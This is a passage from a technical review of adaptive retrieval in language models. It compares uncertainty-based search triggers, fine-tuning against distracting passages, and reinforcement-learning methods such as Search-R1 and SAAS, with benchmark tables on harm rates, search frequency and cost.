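| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 22% | 27% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 73.6% | 10.0% | 12.6% | 27% | 20% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 50.0% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 27% | 40% |
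| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 17.4% | 5.0% | 24% | 17% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 16.4% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 6% | 60% |

TriviaQA lost many correct answers to searching because the model could already answer 64% of its questions without it. The passages weren't unusually distracting, since TriviaQA's harm rate is among the lowest in the table. SQuAD has a higher harm rate, but searching turned a right answer wrong on less than 5% of its questions because the model could answer so few on its own.

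MuSiQue's harm rate of 60% is based on only 53 questions that the model answered correctly without passages. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which a different prompt could easily change. Some of the rescues and harms throughout the table may also have nothing to do with what the passages say. The perfect trigger's score counts every lucky change in its favor, so it is slightly too high. Asking each question twice without passages would show how often the answers change anyway.

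Pandey measured a harm rate of 51% for a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary retrieval. That is about twice the typical figure here, partly because Pandey used exact match, a stricter metric.

Even the perfect trigger, which would remove all of this harm, leaves 196 of the 500 Natural Questions questions (39%) wrong. Always searching led the model to get only 56 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without searching. For this model and retriever, failing to correct wrong answers is a much bigger problem than distraction from known answers.

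The perfect trigger also allows at most one search. On MuSiQue, a single search didn't help, but Adaptive-RAG, which can search repeatedly, reached 14.0%.

### How much harm real triggers prevented

For each dataset, the next table shows how much the best of the 27 uncertainty scores and the perfect trigger each improve on always searching.

| | Accuracy with the best score | Gain over always searching | Perfect trigger's gain | Share achieved | Questions searched |
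|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 51.2% | 1.6 points | 11.2 points | 14% | 81% |
| SQuAD | 31.8% | 0.6 | 4.8 | 13% | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 66.2% | 5.2 | 12.6 | 41% | 28% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 38.4% | 1.0 | 12.6 | 8% | 98% |
| HotpotQA | 41.4% | 0.4 | 5.0 | 8% | 99% |
| MuSiQue | 10.4% | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6% | 99% |

Even these shares are too high, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues picked the best score for each dataset after seeing the results. Someone building a system would have to choose a method in advance. The gains on SQuAD and the three multi-step datasets are two to five questions out of 500, well within the range of chance.

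TriviaQA is the only clear success, partly because always searching does poorly there, so a trigger can improve on it just by searching less. Compared with never searching, the best trigger gained 2.6 of a possible 10 points (26%) on TriviaQA and did slightly worse on MuSiQue.

Dong and colleagues compared each trigger with a fairer baseline, the best policy that treats all questions alike. They chose thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another. With the small passage pools, retrieval spoiled only 2–4% of all answers. If the system could read an average of two passages per question, the trigger gained at most 1.1 points over this baseline.

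Retrieval did more harm when it searched the whole Wikipedia index. Qwen3-8B gained 5.1 points on TriviaQA by skipping the search for 61% of questions, about 30% of what a perfect allocation of passages could have gained under the same limit. The possible gain was just as large on Natural Questions, but the same model gained only 0.6 points, or 4% of it. A trigger therefore can't help unless retrieval does harm, and it may help little even when retrieval does a lot of harm.

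The 32B model seemed to gain 3.5 points on Natural Questions, but the gain shrank to 0.4 under F1 because the model wrote longer answers when it had passages. The 8B model's gain on TriviaQA was about the same under both measures.

### Do newer models do better?

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 500 questions from each of the same six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. If its confidence was below a threshold chosen on separate questions, the system retrieved up to five passages and asked again.

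| Average over three models and six datasets | F1 |
|---|---|
| Never search | 40.1 |
| Always search | 46.7 |
| Search when confidence is low | 48.3 |
| Better of the two answers for each question | 52.3 |

Retrieved text still distracts these models. Always searching lowered Gemini's average score on 2WikiMultihopQA and TriviaQA, and Claude's on TriviaQA. Across all the tests, choosing the better of the answers with and without searching each time would have gained 5.6 points over always searching. The confidence trigger gained 1.6 points, or 29% of that possible improvement.

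But better selection can't explain the whole gain. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the trigger made GPT-5.5 search for every question, as the always-search policy does, yet F1 was 1.5 points higher with the trigger. Random variation between runs could account for that difference. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.5 skipped the search for 1.2% of questions and gained 3.4 points, although skipping those searches could have added at most 1.2 points.

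Sah and colleagues also ran a check that avoids this problem, using the confidence scores to choose between stored answers from the never-search and always-search runs. With a threshold of 1.0, Gemini searched on 63% of the questions and scored 50.0, the same as its average when it always searched. The comparison isn't exact because the check leaves out a few questions without a usable confidence score. It suggests that using Gemini's stated confidence to decide when to search saved over a third of the searches but didn't make the answers more accurate.

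*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* reports a less encouraging result for Qwen2.5 32B on 500 multiple-choice medical questions from each of three sets. The AUC below measures how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

| | Right without retrieval | Helped by retrieval | Hurt by retrieval | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 23 | 17 | 0.78 |
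| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8% | 11 | 13 | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 66 | 13 | 0.51 |

Confidence scores were informative on the two easier sets, where retrieval changed little, but useless on the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most. The paper calls this a paradox and recommends always searching on subjects where nobody has checked the scores.

The recommendation is sensible, but the failure lowers accuracy less than the paper's title suggests. Retrieval hurt 13 of the 500 MedXpertQA answers, so even a perfect trigger would have beaten always searching by only 2.6 points. Each question had ten options, so guessing alone would get about 50 right, and the model got 74. Many of its correct answers were probably guesses, and no confidence score can identify which guesses happened to be right.

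### Adaptive retrieval in mathematics

Models can look up more than facts. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) let Llama 3.1 8B search a collection of mathematical texts or worked problems while it solved problems step by step. The model decided when to search and wrote its own queries.

| | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH-500 (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
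| Step-by-step reasoning, no search | 82.1% | 44.2% |
| One search before every problem | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| Model decides when to search | 83.2% | 50.6% |

Searching before every problem made the model less accurate on both sets, while letting it decide when to search made it more accurate. The details of the MATH-500 result suggest an explanation other than avoiding distraction, even though the overall pattern fits that one.

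The model searched on 38.8% of the MATH-500 problems. Compared with reasoning alone, it got 25 of these right that it had previously got wrong, and 25 wrong that it had previously got right. In one success, it had to factor a polynomial and had first assumed that $x^4+4$ couldn't be broken down further. A search returned the identity

$$x^4+4=(x^2+2x+2)(x^2-2x+2),$$

and the model reached the right answer. But such rescues only balanced the losses.

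The entire improvement of 32 problems therefore came from problems on which the model didn't search, so retrieved text can't have caused it. One possible cause is the prompt, which differed from the one for ordinary reasoning and offered the option of searching. Shakya and colleagues instead credit the model's ability to judge what it knows.

The model's decision not to search was informative. It solved 63.7% of the problems on which it didn't search, compared with about 30% of those on which it did. Shakya and colleagues compare the 63.7% with the 44.2% that ordinary reasoning achieved on all the problems, a difference of 19.5 points. Much of that difference arises because the model searched more often on harder problems, from 14% of the easiest problems to 60% of the hardest. Their counts imply that ordinary reasoning solved about 53% of the problems on which the adaptive system didn't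 search, so the gain on the same problems is about 10 points.

Of the problems where the model searched, it could solve roughly 58 without searching, but it got 25 of those wrong when it searched, a harm rate of about 43%. Some of these errors may come from the changed prompt, since a small change early in a long chain of reasoning can alter the final answer. On the hardest level, where it searched most, the model solved 21.6% of the problems, compared with 23.9% without search.

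## Can models be trained to search when needed and to use what they find?

Training has improved both skills, but it has helped models use passages more than it has helped them decide when to search. Fine-tuning on a mixture of good and bad passages makes a model harder to distract. Reinforcement learning, the leading approach since 2025, rewards correct answers, so the model learns when to search, what to search for and how to use the results at the same time. The usual reward includes no penalty for searching, so models trained with it come to search for almost every question. A penalty can halve the number of searches, but it has to depend on what the model already knows.

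### Learning to read good and bad passages

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) considered it unsurprising that bad passages mislead language models, because the models don't normally learn from text with retrieved passages in front of it. In one of their examples, Llama 2 13B could name the actor who plays Jason in *General Hospital*, but not when its prompt included a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett.

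Their remedy was a short round of fine-tuning. Each training question came with the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability, and the model was always trained to give the correct answer. To do well on all three, the model has to use a passage when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't. For Natural Questions, 1,000 training questions were enough. For multi-step questions, GPT-3 wrote the intermediate steps, and the researchers kept those that passed a consistency check.

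The table shows how many points the resulting model gained, on average, over two versions fine-tuned on other data.

| Passage at test time | Gain over training without passages | Gain over training on top results only |
|---|---|---|
| Top Google result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random passage | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Including bad passages in training mattered a lot only when the test passage was random, and a working search engine rarely ranks a random passage first. When the test passage was a real top search result, nearly all the benefit came from training with any passages, good or bad.

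Neither a larger model nor worked examples in the prompt replaced this training. On Natural Questions without a search, the trained 13B model scored 34.1%, and a Llama 2 70B without this training scored 38.4%. With the top Google result, the 13B model scored 45.7% and the 70B model 42.4%. Worked examples that included passages lowered accuracy by more than two points compared with examples that had none, apparently because they encouraged the model to trust whatever it received.

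In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) used a similar mixture to prepare Llama 2 7B for one fixed collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. Most training questions came with a gold document and four distractors. Some came with distractors only, which pushes the model to memorise those answers. The target answers included reasoning that quoted the supporting sentences word for word, so the model had to find the evidence before it answered.

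The next table covers medical questions, HotpotQA and three collections of programming documentation, for which the model had to write a correct line of code.

| Score (%) | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers, no documents | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Same model, with documents | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
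| RAFT, with documents | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| RAFT without the written reasoning | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |

Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone left the model easy to distract. Giving it documents lowered its score by 18 points on Hugging Face and 26 on TensorFlow Hub. RAFT removed that loss, but on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it did no better than the fine-tuned model without documents. The HotpotQA gap looks too large to reflect how well the models read documents. A fine-tuned model that scores 4% with documents is probably giving answers in the wrong form, and Zhang, Patil and colleagues attribute the untuned model's poor results to answer style.

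*LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) applied the same recipe to technical manuals, giving the model one gold passage and two distractors per question. Neither version teaches a model when to search, because the passages are always provided.

### Filtering instead of training

Corrective RAG (2024) leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a small model that scores each retrieved passage for relevance before the answering model reads it. The system keeps the useful parts of passages that score well. If every passage scores badly, it discards them all and searches the web instead.

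Some search agents now use a language model for this job. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), which trains small models to search, includes a prompt for a summariser that reads the retrieved documents and passes on one to three relevant sentences, or reports that it found nothing helpful. This keeps distracting text away from the answering model, but the answering model can't recover a fact the summariser missed.

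Yoran and colleagues tested a filter that runs after the model reads a retrieved passage. The system writes one answer with the passage and one without it. A separate 407-million-parameter model then judges whether the passage supports the first answer. If it doesn't, the system returns the second, a fallback that FLARE and Self-RAG lack.

With the filter, retrieval no longer lowered accuracy on any of five datasets, including StrategyQA, where it had done so before. But the filter also rejected many good passages, which reduced the gains where retrieval helped. The researchers examined cases where a passage had led to a correct answer but the filter found little support for it. In about half of them, the passage did support the answer. The method also doesn't save any searches, because it needs both answers for every question.

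### Search-R1: rewarding the final answer

Self-RAG learned when to search by imitating labelled examples. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that such methods depend on high-quality demonstrations, which are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs only questions with known answers. The model tries each question, and training makes the choices it made in successful attempts more likely.

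*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this to searching. The prompt instructs the model to reason first and to search if it lacks some knowledge, with no limit on the number of searches. When the model writes a query between two search tags, the system pauses generation, retrieves three Wikipedia passages and adds them to the text. The model then reasons again and either searches or answers. Its reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

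The invented example below shows five attempts at one question. GRPO, one of the two training algorithms the researchers tried, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, which is 0.6 here.

| Attempt | Searches | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory, correctly | 0 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Answers from memory, wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Searches and reads the passage correctly | 1 | 1 | +0.4 |
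| Searches repeatedly, then answers correctly | 4 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Searches and repeats a fact about a namesake | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

Training then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in failed ones. Those tokens include the model's decision to search, its query and its interpretation of the result. A mistake at any of these steps usually produces a wrong answer, so the same reward trains all of them.

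It also compares attempts with a search to attempts without one, which FLARE and Self-RAG never do. If the attempts with a search succeed more often, searching becomes more likely on similar questions. In effect, training estimates $\Delta(q)$, the gain from searching, by trial and error.

The retrieved passages need special treatment because the model didn't write them. In simplified form, with $A$ for the difference from the average, training increases

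$$\sum_t I_t\,A\,\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$, and $I_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. Self-RAG masks passages out of its loss in the same way. Without the mask, the average score of the 7B model fell from 43.1% to 34.3%, because training also pushed it to predict the text of the passages.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on seven datasets. Their main results come from PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model's prediction of the reward instead of the group average.

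| Exact match (%), Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| Plain RAG | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

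Some of Search-R1's lead over plain RAG probably comes from learning the expected answer format, since the plain RAG model had no such training. Reinforcement learning without search raised the average by 9.5 points, and better formatting is one likely reason. Formatting is a harder way to explain the gains on 2Wiki and MuSiQue. Plain RAG's single search did little or nothing for accuracy on either dataset, while Search-R1, which can look up one fact and then the next, scored about 14 points higher on both. Training helped the 3B model less, raising its average from 27.0% with plain RAG to 33.6% with GRPO, the best 3B result.

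### What happens when searching is free

In the table of attempts, answering from memory earns the same credit as searching four times, so the reward does not favour searching less. Searching is also safer on most questions. Jin, Zeng and colleagues found that the model searched more and more as training went on.

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers only. By step 50, nearly every attempt included a search. By the end of training, about half of the agent's searches came after it had already found enough evidence. Once nearly every attempt includes a search, there are too few answers from memory to compare against, so the model can't learn when a search is unnecessary.

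Some developers have rewarded models for extra searching. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, which rewards each repeated search a little less than the one before, and Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra search calls. These rewards make sense for questions that need persistence, but they would increase needless searching on easy ones.

Tang and colleagues tried to discourage unnecessary searches with a fixed penalty per search, but training collapsed at around step 250. The model cut its searches sharply, including the ones it needed, and its accuracy fell. A fixed penalty is the same whether the model searches for the capital of France, which it probably knows, or an obscure actor's birthplace, which it probably doesn't.

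### A price only for needless searches

SAAS instead charges the model according to what it can already answer. During training, the model tries each question several times with search turned off and several times with it turned on. If at least two attempts without search are correct, the system classes the question as one that needs no search. If none are correct but some attempts with search are, it classes the question as one that does. With $N$ for the number of searches in an attempt and $N_{\min}$ for the fewest in any successful attempt, the charge is

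$$\text{charge}=\begin{cases}\alpha N & \text{if the question needs no search}\\ \alpha\max(0,\,N-N_{\min}) & \text{if it needs one}\\ 0 & \text{if the attempts don't settle it.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each search. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so the model can't gain from a quick wrong answer. It also starts only once accuracy has stopped improving, after the model has learned to search well.

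These classes are close to the labels a perfect trigger would need. Unlike GPT-4's labels for Self-RAG, they come from testing the model itself. SAAS repeats the test as the model learns, which matters because the questions it can answer without search change during training. In one run, their share rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When Tang and colleagues fixed the classes before training, the 3B model's average accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%.

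The next table gives averages over seven datasets for Qwen2.5 7B, with a language model judging the answers. The HiPRAG method also penalises unnecessary searches, but it judges each search step separately. The third column covers questions the model could answer from memory.

| | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched although it knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.1% | 0 | – |
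| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

SAAS came within about a point of HiPRAG with fewer than half the searches. On TriviaQA, where the model knows more of the answers, both scored 74.0%, but SAAS made 0.56 searches per question and HiPRAG 2.04. SAAS lost more accuracy on Natural Questions, where it scored 47.8% and HiPRAG 56.0%.

The search penalty may not explain all of the 5.8-point lead over Search-R1, because the two methods also differ in other ways, including the accuracy reward. The 3B model's training record isolates the penalty's effect better. When the penalty began, searches fell from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady. The penalty therefore cut searches by about half without noticeably improving the answers. The 7B model still searched on nearly half the questions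 it could have answered without searching.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

All these methods train on questions that have answers. Users also ask questions that don't, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, or what the capital of Georgia is, without saying whether they mean the country or the US state. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable in one of these ways, and tested nine models on them with and without search. The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which includes pointing out the problem or asking what the user means.

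| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable ones | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correctness | 382 | 765 |

One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in abstention. Its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average and Kimi K2 lost nothing. For most of these models, search brought a large gain on answerable questions and a small loss on unanswerable ones.

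Tokens per correctness is the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones, counting correct abstentions. The cost of one response is

$$\text{cost}=\text{tokens written}+0.25\times\text{tokens read}+500\times\text{searches}.$$

The weights reflect typical prices. A response that takes two searches, reads 3,000 tokens and writes 200 costs 1,950 weighted tokens: 200 for the searches, 750 for reading and 1,000 for writing. If half of such responses are correct, the cost per correct response is 3,900 weighted tokens.

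Xie and colleagues also varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Accuracy here is the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Searches allowed | Accuracy | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 13 | 60.7% | 8,438 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Almost all the benefit came from the first three searches. Allowing 19 doubled token use and lowered accuracy by less than a point, which may be chance. Average accuracy stayed nearly flat because changes in opposite directions offset each other, with correct abstentions falling from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range. The trend is more reliable than the absolute values, because the paper's main results report only 1,020 tokens per correctness for o4-mini with up to ten searches.

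A search can be worthwhile even if it raises the cost per correct response. The first search in the table raised that cost almost fivefold but also brought the largest gain in accuracy. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the right stopping point depends on the task, and that a medical question may justify searches that a casual one doesn't. They also measured waste more directly, by cutting off the searches in successful attempts and checking whether the model would still have been right. Six models made 0.62 searches per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough.

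The models handle unanswerable questions poorly partly because documents seldom state that something is unknown. They correctly abstained on only 16–20% of these questions when everything they retrieved suggested an answer, compared with 89–99% when everything they retrieved indicated that there was none. This difference may exaggerate the effect of the documents, since the questions in the second group were probably more obviously unanswerable.

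Simply telling six models that they could abstain raised correct abstentions from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut tokens per correctness from 733 to 555, but it lowered scores on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Some of the needless searching seems to happen because models treat every question as answerable.

### How often deployed models search

Commercial models now come with a built-in web search tool. Once a developer turns it on, the model decides while answering whether to search and what to search for. Kale (2025) reports in *Look It Up* that documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests the model assesses whether a search would improve its response. The companies don't expose the signals behind that decision, so outsiders can judge it only by the models' behavior.

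In August 2026, Kale tested four models, none of them its developer's newest, allowing at most two searches per question. One set had 288 questions about facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as who currently holds a post, so every question required a search.

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 87.5% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
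| Correct with built-in search | 68.4% | 60.8% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| Correct with a fixed Google search | 87.8% | 85.3% | 90.9% | 88.1% |

The models searched for most of these questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. The last row shows plain RAG, in which a simple program searched Google for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results. This beat the built-in tools by 19 to 25 points. Missed searches explain at most 13 points of the gap for any model. The rest must come from differences in the queries, the search engines and how each system presented the results.

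The other set had 783 questions about older facts, which the models could in principle answer from memory. Each model answered them once without search and once with search available. Kale's counts for two of the models are consistent enough that we can work out how well each model's decisions to search matched what it knew.

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right with search off | 52% | 41% |
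| Searched when it was wrong alone | 97% | 95% |
| Searched when it was right alone | 60% | 75% |
| Wrong answers corrected, of those searched | 68% | 67% |
| Right answers spoiled, of those searched | 11% | 14% |

These models almost never skipped a search they needed, but they also searched for most of the questions they could already answer. They were still far more selective than Self-RAG 7B, which searched about equally often for hard and easy questions. Favoring search also makes sense here, because searching corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right answers wrong. Avoiding every error introduced by searching would have added about 4 points to Haiku's score. The search tools cost $10 per 1,000 searches, so each unnecessary search costs one cent.

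Kale also found that accuracy fell as the number of searches rose. GPT-5-mini was right on 94% of the older questions when it didn't search, 86% with one search and 65% with two. Kale interprets this as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can do harm. But models search more when a question is hard, so accuracy would fall even if every search helped.

Two people sorted a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. The most common causes were bad queries and poor sources. One question was about who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, but the model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a different chief executive. For every model, failure to use good evidence accounted for no more than 17% of the errors.

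Access to search also made the models overconfident. On the older questions, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 8–14 points without search and 17–27 points with it. A system that accepted a rewritten answer only when the model was confident in it would therefore let through more errors than its first check suggests.

### Which parts of FLARE and Self-RAG survive

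Self-RAG's most durable idea is having the model request searches in the text it generates. FLARE-instruct did the same through prompting, but GPT-3.5 wrote too few search commands. Search-R1 uses essentially the same design but adds training, and it searches too often. Self-RAG's masking of retrieved passages during training has also lasted, but the training signal now comes from outcomes instead of GPT-4's judgments.

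Neither Search-R1 nor SAAS checks token probabilities before a search, as FLARE does, although Jin, Zeng and colleagues suggest adjusting retrieval to the model's uncertainty as future work. Search-R1 does share FLARE's idea of basing queries on what the model will need next. It writes each query after reasoning about what it still needs to know, so it doesn't have to draft a sentence or delete words from it. Of FLARE's ideas, further work on this one could still help most, because bad queries cause so many of the failures in built-in search.

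Self-RAG reads each passage separately and grades the result, whereas Search-R1 puts all three passages into one text and relies on training to teach the model how to use them. Grading now appears mainly in separate filters, such as the summariser in *Search, Do not Guess*. Commercial assistants may run similar checks, but external tests can't detect them.
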